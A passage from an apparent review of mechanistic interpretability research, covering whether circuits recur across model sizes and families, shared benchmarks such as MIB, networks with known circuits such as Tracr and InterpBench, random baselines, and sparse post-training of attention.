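A circuit can remain valid for every version of a task in one model but be absent from another. Most circuit findings come from small models, so their value for larger ones depends on how often mechanisms recur across models. The universality hypothesis is that they do recur. Trott quotes a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues on what this would mean for research. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue features once, in a kind of "periodic table". If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models separately and hope that these stop changing every year.

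*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, finds evidence for a weak form of the universality hypothesis but not for the strong form, which holds that the same core circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) report a mixed result in *A Toy Model of Universality*, for which they trained very small networks on group operations, a class of calculations that includes modular addition. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learn for these operations, but it was arbitrary which members of the family a given network learned and in what order.

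When comparing language models, it helps to ask separately whether they show the same behaviour, whether they use the same algorithm, and whether they carry out each step with the same kind of part. Two models can behave the same way but use different algorithms. They can also carry out the same algorithm with different parts, since circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found within single models.

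### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through the training of the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns (completing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he"). They tested behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In models of up to 2.8 billion, they also searched at each of 154 training checkpoints for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

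All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance, and they learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. The relevant heads also formed at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and Name Mover Heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model began to solve IOI.

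The evidence about algorithms comes mainly from IOI. Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M by hand and found mostly the same steps as in GPT-2 Small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. For each step, they divided the damage from ablating the heads expected to perform it by the damage from ablating every head that could perform it. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable for the rest of training.

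The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model kept solving the task. Pythia-160M's circuit also has no Duplicate Token Heads, although the circuits of larger models do. Heads that suppress repeated names mostly suppress the wrong name in Pythia, which helps the model, whereas in GPT-2 Small they work against the right answer.

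Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and number of nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But this range includes only six Pythia sizes. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant.

These results are good evidence that larger Pythia models still use the indirect object identification (IOI) steps found in a small one, but weaker evidence that they use no other steps. The researchers took the steps from the 160-million-parameter model and measured how much of the effect passed through them in the other models. A step that only the 2.8-billion-parameter model had would therefore appear only as part of the effect left unexplained.

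### The timing and position of previous-token heads

Tigges and colleagues used one training run of each model size. Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine runs with different random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran ten English stories of about 1,000 words each through the models and calculated what share of each head's attention went to the preceding token.

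In all four sizes, the strongest such head emerged around training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. The 0.95 is less striking than it looks, because two curves that simply switch from low to high, one at the 12th of 16 points and the other at the 13th, would already have a correlation of about 0.86. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

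The heads' position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, even though only the seed had changed. Across model sizes, their positions had little in common, except that the heads were slightly more likely to form in middle layers.

Trott measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the experiment can't show that the heads have the same function. The common timing may also result from shared training data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn frequent patterns first, in which case every Pythia model would learn the same things at about the same time. Both studies used only Pythia, so neither could test this explanation on models trained on other text.

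### Heads that recur but stop mattering

A type of attention head can lose its role as model size changes, even if it is present at every size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found this for few-shot learning, where the prompt gives examples of a task (ten in this study) and the model must solve another. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding that output to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

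Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because induction heads often score fairly high as function vector heads, and vice versa, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally for few-shot learning. Function vector heads mattered increasingly more as models grew, and above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones. Induction heads still behaved about as strongly in the large models as in the small ones, so finding them in a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't show that they contribute to few-shot learning as they do in a 70-million-parameter one. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

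Part of the disagreement with earlier work is about which behaviour to explain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which made the case for induction heads, instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, they found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. The 2022 paper acknowledged that its evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

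### Three models of the same size

Model families can differ as much as model sizes. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 7 billion parameters in total but activates only some of them for each token. Xu picked out heads by where they attend, removed each group, and measured the change in accuracy on IOI, in percentage points:

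| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Name Mover pattern removed | S-Inhibition pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 88% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 59% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but a different kind of head matters most in each. In Pythia 1B, heads that attend like Name Movers seem unnecessary, which appears to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But removing them together with the S-Inhibition group cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name, so the model may compensate when only one group is missing. Tigges and colleagues also used a different method. They measured direct routes between heads and counted a head only if it passed a test of its function. The two studies may therefore agree more than their main results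 suggest.

Accuracy also does not capture every effect. Removing the S-Inhibition group from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The models did not differ on everything, since previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE when they had to recall which city a named person lived in. Xu's figures should be treated with some caution because the same paper reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found 99.3% on very similar sentences, so the set-ups must differ in some way.

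### Grouped-query and multi-head attention

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention affects its circuits more than the model's size does. An attention head computes a query from the current token, and this query represents the information to look for. The head compares the query with a key from each earlier token and copies a mixture of the tokens' values. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads, so seven query heads share each KV head.

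Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, by counting how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to cut the model's performance by 80%. A low count means the circuit is concentrated.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
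| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The induction task uses random repeated tokens, and Pythia-160M can't do it. The factual-recall column covers facts that all three models in a family can recall. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports eight ablations on this task in its text but one in its table.

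Venkatesh concludes from these figures that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than researchers assume. But the counts are not directly comparable, because ablating a KV head disables every query head that shares it. One ablation in Qwen2.5 therefore removes six or seven query heads, which for IOI is more than the two to five heads needed in Pythia. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable between seven and 42 query heads, depending on how many different KV heads they hit. A large difference clearly remains only for factual recall.

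The single bottleneck also seems unlikely to be a circuit for the task. In the two larger Qwen models it lies in the first layer, and the same KV head is critical for both IOI and factual recall, which have little in common. Damage there may simply disrupt how the model processes its input. Xu found a similar effect in OLMo 1B, where removing five random first-layer heads cut accuracy at continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by an average of 58 points. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from a middle layer, which can't rule out this explanation. If the bottleneck is general, monitoring it would reveal little about how the model does any particular task.

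Comparing these six models can't separate the effect of attention type from that of model family, because every model with grouped-query attention is a Qwen2.5 and every model with multi-head attention is a Pythia. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual recall prompts differed too, with questions and answers for Qwen2.5 and plain sentences for Pythia. Adding more sizes from the same two families would not help. Separating the effects would require training pairs of models that differ only in attention type, or at least comparing several families with each type.

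Some results do differ with model size. The bottleneck for IOI is in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but the first layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter one. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it answered correctly, the number of ablations needed fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. But the largest Pythia needed 93 ablations on a different set of facts, so the count depends heavily on the prompts.

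### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If parts in small and large models correspond, researchers should be able to use one circuit to predict the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this in the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes:

1. They score how important each part of the small model is for a task.
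2. They multiply these scores by a matrix to get a score for each part of the larger model.
3. They run the larger model with a mixture of clean and corrupted activity in each part, using more clean activity where the score is higher.
4. They adjust the matrix until the larger model's output is close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many parts.

They trained some matrices on one set of tasks and tested them on another. Their measure averages faithfulness over circuits of every size, and an untrained matrix scores about 0.25. On multiple-choice questions, the best predicted circuits compared with circuits found directly in the larger model as follows:

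| Small to larger model | Direct search | Prediction | Prediction as share of direct | Same, after subtracting the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.51 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 1.02 | 0.46 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 1.07 | 0.30 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.37 | 33% | 14% |
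| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 1.13 | 0.33 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the fourth column. The last column is fairer because even an untrained matrix achieves partial recovery, and it shows that the Qwen predictions recover very little. The only full success came where direct search did worst, so the prediction was compared against a weak baseline. Still, in the 1B-to-3B case, scrambling either the small model's scores or the learned matrix made the predictions worse on every task, so the method does use real correspondences between parts of the models. The study did not test whether edges correspond better or worse than nodes.

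### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) directly studied a large model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They examined how it answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it outputs the matching letter (A, B, C or D) once it has identified the right answer. They took the questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using six subjects on which Chinchilla does particularly well.

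The methods for finding the circuit's components scaled to the larger model. The researchers began with logit attribution, which calculates how much each component's output directly raises the score of each answer letter. A single run of the model gives these figures for all 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers patched the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's answer.

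The researchers used attention patterns to identify what some of these heads do. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally, or favour one fixed letter whatever the answer. The researchers also found earlier heads that move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. They had not worked out most of the steps before that, and they did not study how the model knows the answer. They also could not explain why two of the heads with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched on their own.

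The researchers had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss on ordinary questions, and guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "third item". Changing the punctuation between the options or dropping the introductory sentence of the prompt made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they must partly depend on the familiar letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute.

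Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about changes of format is therefore fair for the labels but not for the other changes. The team found the relevant heads in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but a description that worked on the original prompts only partly predicted the heads' behaviour on new ones. This is a more specific problem than a failure to scale, and circuits in small models have it too.

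### Tasks that small models can do

Comparing a mechanism across sizes requires a task that even the small models can perform. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks partly for that reason, and warn that trends may differ on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms. Trott deliberately chose one of the simplest things an attention head can do. Agreement between sizes on such tasks can't reveal a mechanism that only large models have, however many sizes a study includes.

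Chinchilla is an exception, but no circuit from a smaller model is available for comparison. Models of the same family with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter on 25% and 26% of MMLU questions, about the rate of guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model chose it on 68%. The two smaller models also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it needs a large network. To find out whether mechanisms recur among large models, researchers would have to compare several of them, from different families, on a task that no small model can do.

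## Benchmarks and networks with known answers

Circuit studies are hard to compare when each team picks its own prompts, ablation method and measure of success. A shared benchmark fixes these choices in advance. Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they know and check whether a method finds it. Both designs leave less to a researcher's judgement, but the benchmarks cover only a few tasks and the networks with known mechanisms are very small.

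### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The largest shared benchmark is MIB, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Two of its four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, are well studied. The other two are multiple-choice tasks that hardly anyone had studied before: questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has easy and hard parts. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small network trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

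MIB has two tracks. In the first, circuit localisation, researchers submit circuits of many sizes for the same task, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Scoring a whole range of sizes means that nobody has to pick a threshold. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

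The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 therefore improves CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD.

The final scores come from a hidden test set. For IOI, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed by fitting particular words. A method could still score well if it suits these four tasks and few others.

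Most of the leading methods are forms of attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for scoring edges. A more careful version, integrated gradients, repeats the estimate at several points between the clean and the corrupted run, interpolating either the model's inputs or its internal activations. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the version that interpolates inputs does best overall. Averaging their CMD scores separately for the familiar and unfamiliar tasks gives a less settled picture (lower is better):

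| Method | IOI and arithmetic (5 model-task pairs) | Colours and ARC (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Random circuits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Of the three methods, the one that does best on the familiar tasks does worst on the unfamiliar ones. All three score worse on the unfamiliar tasks, mainly because of Llama. With the inputs version, Llama's score worsens from 0.00 on both familiar tasks to between 0.11 and 0.22 on the others, while Gemma's scores hardly differ.

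Results on a single task and model can mislead even more. Exact activation patching, which tests each edge separately, had the best score (0.02, where lower is better) on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the field's favourite task and model. On the same task in Qwen it scored 0.49, far worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is so slow that they used fewer prompts, and because testing edges one at a time can miss interactions between them.

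CMD also depends little on how well a method does with circuits small enough to read. It gives equal weight to every percentage point of edges, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges, about 325 in GPT-2 Small, account for only 1% of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at these sizes but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the best averages in the table.

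### Locating a single variable

The second track, causal variable localisation, is about finding where a model stores one intermediate result. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace the features that supposedly represent the carry with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If they have found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

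The most successful method, distributed alignment search, learns directions in the model's activity from examples of what each swap should do. Sparse autoencoders are trained without such examples, so their lower scores are unsurprising. But their features also did no better than the model's neurons when researchers selected both in the same way. For the answer to easy ARC questions in Gemma, the average scores across layers were 88% for the learned directions, 82% for neurons and 70% for autoencoder features. Swapping the entire activity vector gave 63%.

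No method located the carry in Gemma, where scores were at chance, and the best method averaged only 52% in Llama. The methods may have failed, or these models may add without a carry or store it in a form that none of the methods can detect. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows how the models add.

### Later entries and the meaning of a ranking

Newer methods have since beaten the original ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which four teams entered ten methods. On the circuit track, the gains came from regularisation and from combining methods. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) took the average, minimum or maximum of each edge's scores from several methods. Non-linear ways of extracting features improved results on the second track. The leaderboard remained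 open after the competition.

Results on four tasks can refute a claim that one method is always better than another, as exact patching's results show, but they can't establish how often a method would succeed on a model's other behaviours. The two neglected tasks made the sample more varied, though all four still had to pass the usual filters.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

MIB mostly scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence that the circuit is correct. A direct test requires knowing the correct circuit in advance. Researchers have often used published circuits as the reference, and some now score automated agents against them, but even the IOI circuit has known gaps.

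Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem by translating a short, known program into the weights of a transformer (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on single tokens become MLPs, and operations that gather information from several tokens become attention heads.

Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "x a c x", the compiled model works as follows:

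1. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. One holds the marks, another holds the running fraction, and the other 12 encode the input. A circuit discovery method should therefore return exactly one MLP and one attention head.

Compiled models are tidier than networks produced by ordinary training. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The model for counting x's still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer followed its program exactly, so the program could no longer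 serve as the known answer. The program stores each number's target position as a category, with a separate dimension for every position, but the compressed model seems to store it as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP, and left other parts unassigned. Training then enforced three conditions:

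- The network gives the right output.
- When the value of a step is replaced with its value on another input, in both the program and the network, the two still give the same output.
- When the activity of an unassigned part is replaced in the same way, the output doesn't change.

The third condition was added to an existing training method. Without it, parts of the network with no assigned role often helped compute the answer, so the intended circuit wasn't the one the network actually used.

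Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 implement small programs, such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam from keywords, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of the program networks. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

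ACDC beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over the nodes. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on hand-found circuits had shown no clear difference between the two. Integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, and plain attribution patching did worst. But every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC on a network that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

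Researchers can also use networks with known circuits to check whether faithfulness tests work. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the true circuit with its average, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, with a median of about 90%. On the task of counting x's, no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right fraction. A correct circuit can therefore fail a standard faithfulness test. Training had made it harmless to replace the activity of one part outside the circuit with its activity on another input, but averaging all of these parts at once can put the network into a state that it never encounters in normal use.

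### Does success on known networks carry over?

These networks resemble ordinary ones in some respects. Their weights have a similar distribution, and their accuracy after ACDC pruning correlates more closely with that of normally trained networks (0.80) than the accuracy of Tracr models does (0.57). Their circuits are also usually harder for ACDC to recover than those in compiled models.

But each network runs only one small algorithm, while a language model runs many that share the same parts. The boundary of the circuit is also unusually sharp, so a method that finds it may not find a blurrier one. In the network trained on IOI, replacing the activity of a typical circuit node changed the output 99% of the time, and replacing that of other nodes almost never did. In GPT-2 Small, the average effect was 0.028 for nodes in the published IOI circuit and 0.009 for those outside it, and some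 nodes outside had larger effects than some inside. (These figures leave out the first MLP, which has a very large effect.)

Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, because a method that can't find circuits here won't give faithful results in the most capable models. That is plausible in general, but plain attribution patching may be an exception. It came last on their networks but did well on MIB's language models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, so the training may have caused the method's failure.

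MIB's own network with a known IOI circuit gives yet another ranking. Integrated gradients over activations had the highest AUROC, at 0.81. The version over inputs had 0.71, lower than plain attribution patching with any of three kinds of ablation. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits. This is a single small network, and random circuits should average 0.5 rather than 0.44, so small differences mean little. Still, the method that best reproduced behaviour on the language models was not the best at finding the edges that researchers had built into this network.

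### Many explanations of one tiny network

A known answer is most useful for checking a method if it is the only right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

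They first did what most circuit studies do, which is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched their activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues then searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. They found 159 ways of matching these steps to the network's activity that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm. MIB's second track uses the same kind of test, so a perfect score there wouldn't prove that a model uses the proposed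 algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off at four gates. The team found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

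These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The XOR search included circuits with superfluous parts, since a circuit only had to give the right output, and the largest circuits contain smaller ones. The test also didn't check whether the full network needs the circuit. Researchers could discard many candidates by requiring small circuits and checking how the network behaves without them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that size alone is enough to choose between circuits, because it is hard to justify rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node. They suggest stricter tests that account for every part left out. Gupta and colleagues' third condition enforces something similar during training.

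They also suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Any explanation that lets an engineer predict or change a network's output may be enough for that purpose, though identifying the algorithm the network runs requires more. Nobody knows how far the problem extends to language models, because their circuits can't be enumerated. The drop with several tasks suggests that networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But even in a network with six hidden neurons, passing the usual tests doesn't rule out a rival explanation.

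### Random networks as a baseline

Another way to check a method is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. The nonsense-task test of pruning did this for circuits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did it for features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights.

They scored the features much as the sparse-activity testbed scored neurons. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens activated it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between words and activity. Scores fell to near chance, so they do depend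 on that link.

The average score may mostly reflect the words themselves. Random layers can preserve much of the pattern in the tokens' starting vectors, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and predict. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Trained models therefore contain something extra that the average score didn't capture. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results against random baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

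In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one, and did as well or better at editing facts, such as changing which country the model places Paris in. However, directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some unrelated direction, so training could still change the features a good deal.

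The results were more mixed when the directions were fixed completely at random. A single feature from this autoencoder identified concepts such as sentiment as accurately as one from a normal autoencoder at the same sparsity (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match by chance. But the random autoencoder's editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal one. In a comparison using another type of autoencoder, the random version explained 58% of the variation in the model's activity, and the normal version explained 85%. Some measures therefore separate learned features from random ones much better than others do, and readers need the baseline to tell which.

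The same team also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. For all four, the recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may not carry over. But an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct most of a network's activity while missing nearly all of its rare features, which may cause its rare behaviours.

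## Methods for covering more behaviours in pretrained models

To explain a behaviour of an existing model, researchers have to think of the behaviour, find its circuit and work out what the parts do. If the circuit has thousands of edges, they may never finish the last step. To reduce this work, some researchers modify the model to make its circuits smaller. Others use software to find behaviours, or AI agents to interpret the circuits.

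### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse models have small circuits, but they take too much compute to replace ordinary models. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model to work in step with an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one half of a "bridge" converts the dense model's activity to the sparse model's, and the other half converts it back.

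Training adds two requirements to ordinary next-token prediction. First, the translations have to be accurate in both directions. Second, hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other partway through, have to give nearly the same output as the dense model. The second requirement trains each sparse layer to compute something that the dense model's other layers can use.

The team tested the idea on a four-layer dense model. For a given task, they pruned the sparse model, chose by hand a node that mattered and seemed to represent something, changed its activity as if the prompt had been different, and sent the change across the bridge. They describe two cases:

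- In the quote-closing task, one channel indicates the type of quote. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the team set the channel to its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.
- In the other task, the model should write a colon after `while True` and start a new line after `return True`. One channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. When the team gave it that value on a `return True` line, the dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

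These results show that the dense model's activity contains a direction that affects the output as expected from the sparse node's meaning. They don't show that the dense model computes this direction the way the sparse model does, since different circuits could produce it. The two cases also used different sparse models, both coupled to the same dense one, so they don't show that a single sparse model can be used in place of a dense model on several tasks.

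Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. Because a sparse copy of a whole frontier model would take too much compute, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Researchers would still be selecting tasks, but for their importance rather than their simplicity.

### Sparse post-training of attention

A cheaper option is to change the existing model itself. In ordinary attention, every token gives at least a little weight to every earlier token, so information can flow along any of these links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on each link. The gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the two tokens' query and key match, and a closed gate blocks the link completely. The gates use the queries and keys the model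 already has, so researchers can load the pretrained weights unchanged and continue training with a new goal:

minimise the expected number of open links, subject to loss ≤ τ

Here τ is a limit set close to the original model's loss. Training increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above τ.

| Model | Original loss | Limit τ | Links left open |
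|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit. A loss increase of 0.02 or 0.04 means the model assigns the correct next token about 2% or 4% less probability on average. On a 64-token text, the length used for GPT-2, 0.22% is fewer than ten open links per head, so in most heads, most tokens don't read from any token. Post-training took one or two weeks on a single H100 chip, far less than training a weight-sparse model from scratch would take.

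To measure circuit size, the team ranked heads and edges by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the logit difference. On a task where GPT-2 copies a string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. The other tasks were IOI and greater-than in GPT-2, and a longer IOI and a docstring task in OLMo. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

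These counts come from rankings made separately for each prompt, so they describe circuits for single prompts, though using a single ranking per task gave largely consistent results. The method leaves the MLPs dense, so it simplifies how information moves between tokens but not what the model does with it at each position.

### Which model the circuit explains

Post-training changes the weights, so a circuit found afterwards is a circuit of the post-trained model. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after post-training, and found an overlap of 40% to 50% on the IOI and greater-than tasks. Whether that is more than chance depends on the length of the lists, since two random lists of 60 heads out of 144 would share about 42%. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

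Draye and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because they think the original circuits are needlessly spread out and post-training is meant to reorganise them. This is reasonable if the developer then deploys the sparse model, because the explanation applies to the model people use, although that model performs slightly worse. If the original model stays in use, the circuit is only a hypothesis about it, which researchers would have to test by intervening on the original.

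Similar loss and benchmark scores can't replace that test, because both are averages over many inputs and the two models could behave differently on rare inputs without changing either average much. Sheng and Fu's comparison of sparse and dense Lean models supports this, since the models' circuits overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

### Sparse weight decomposition

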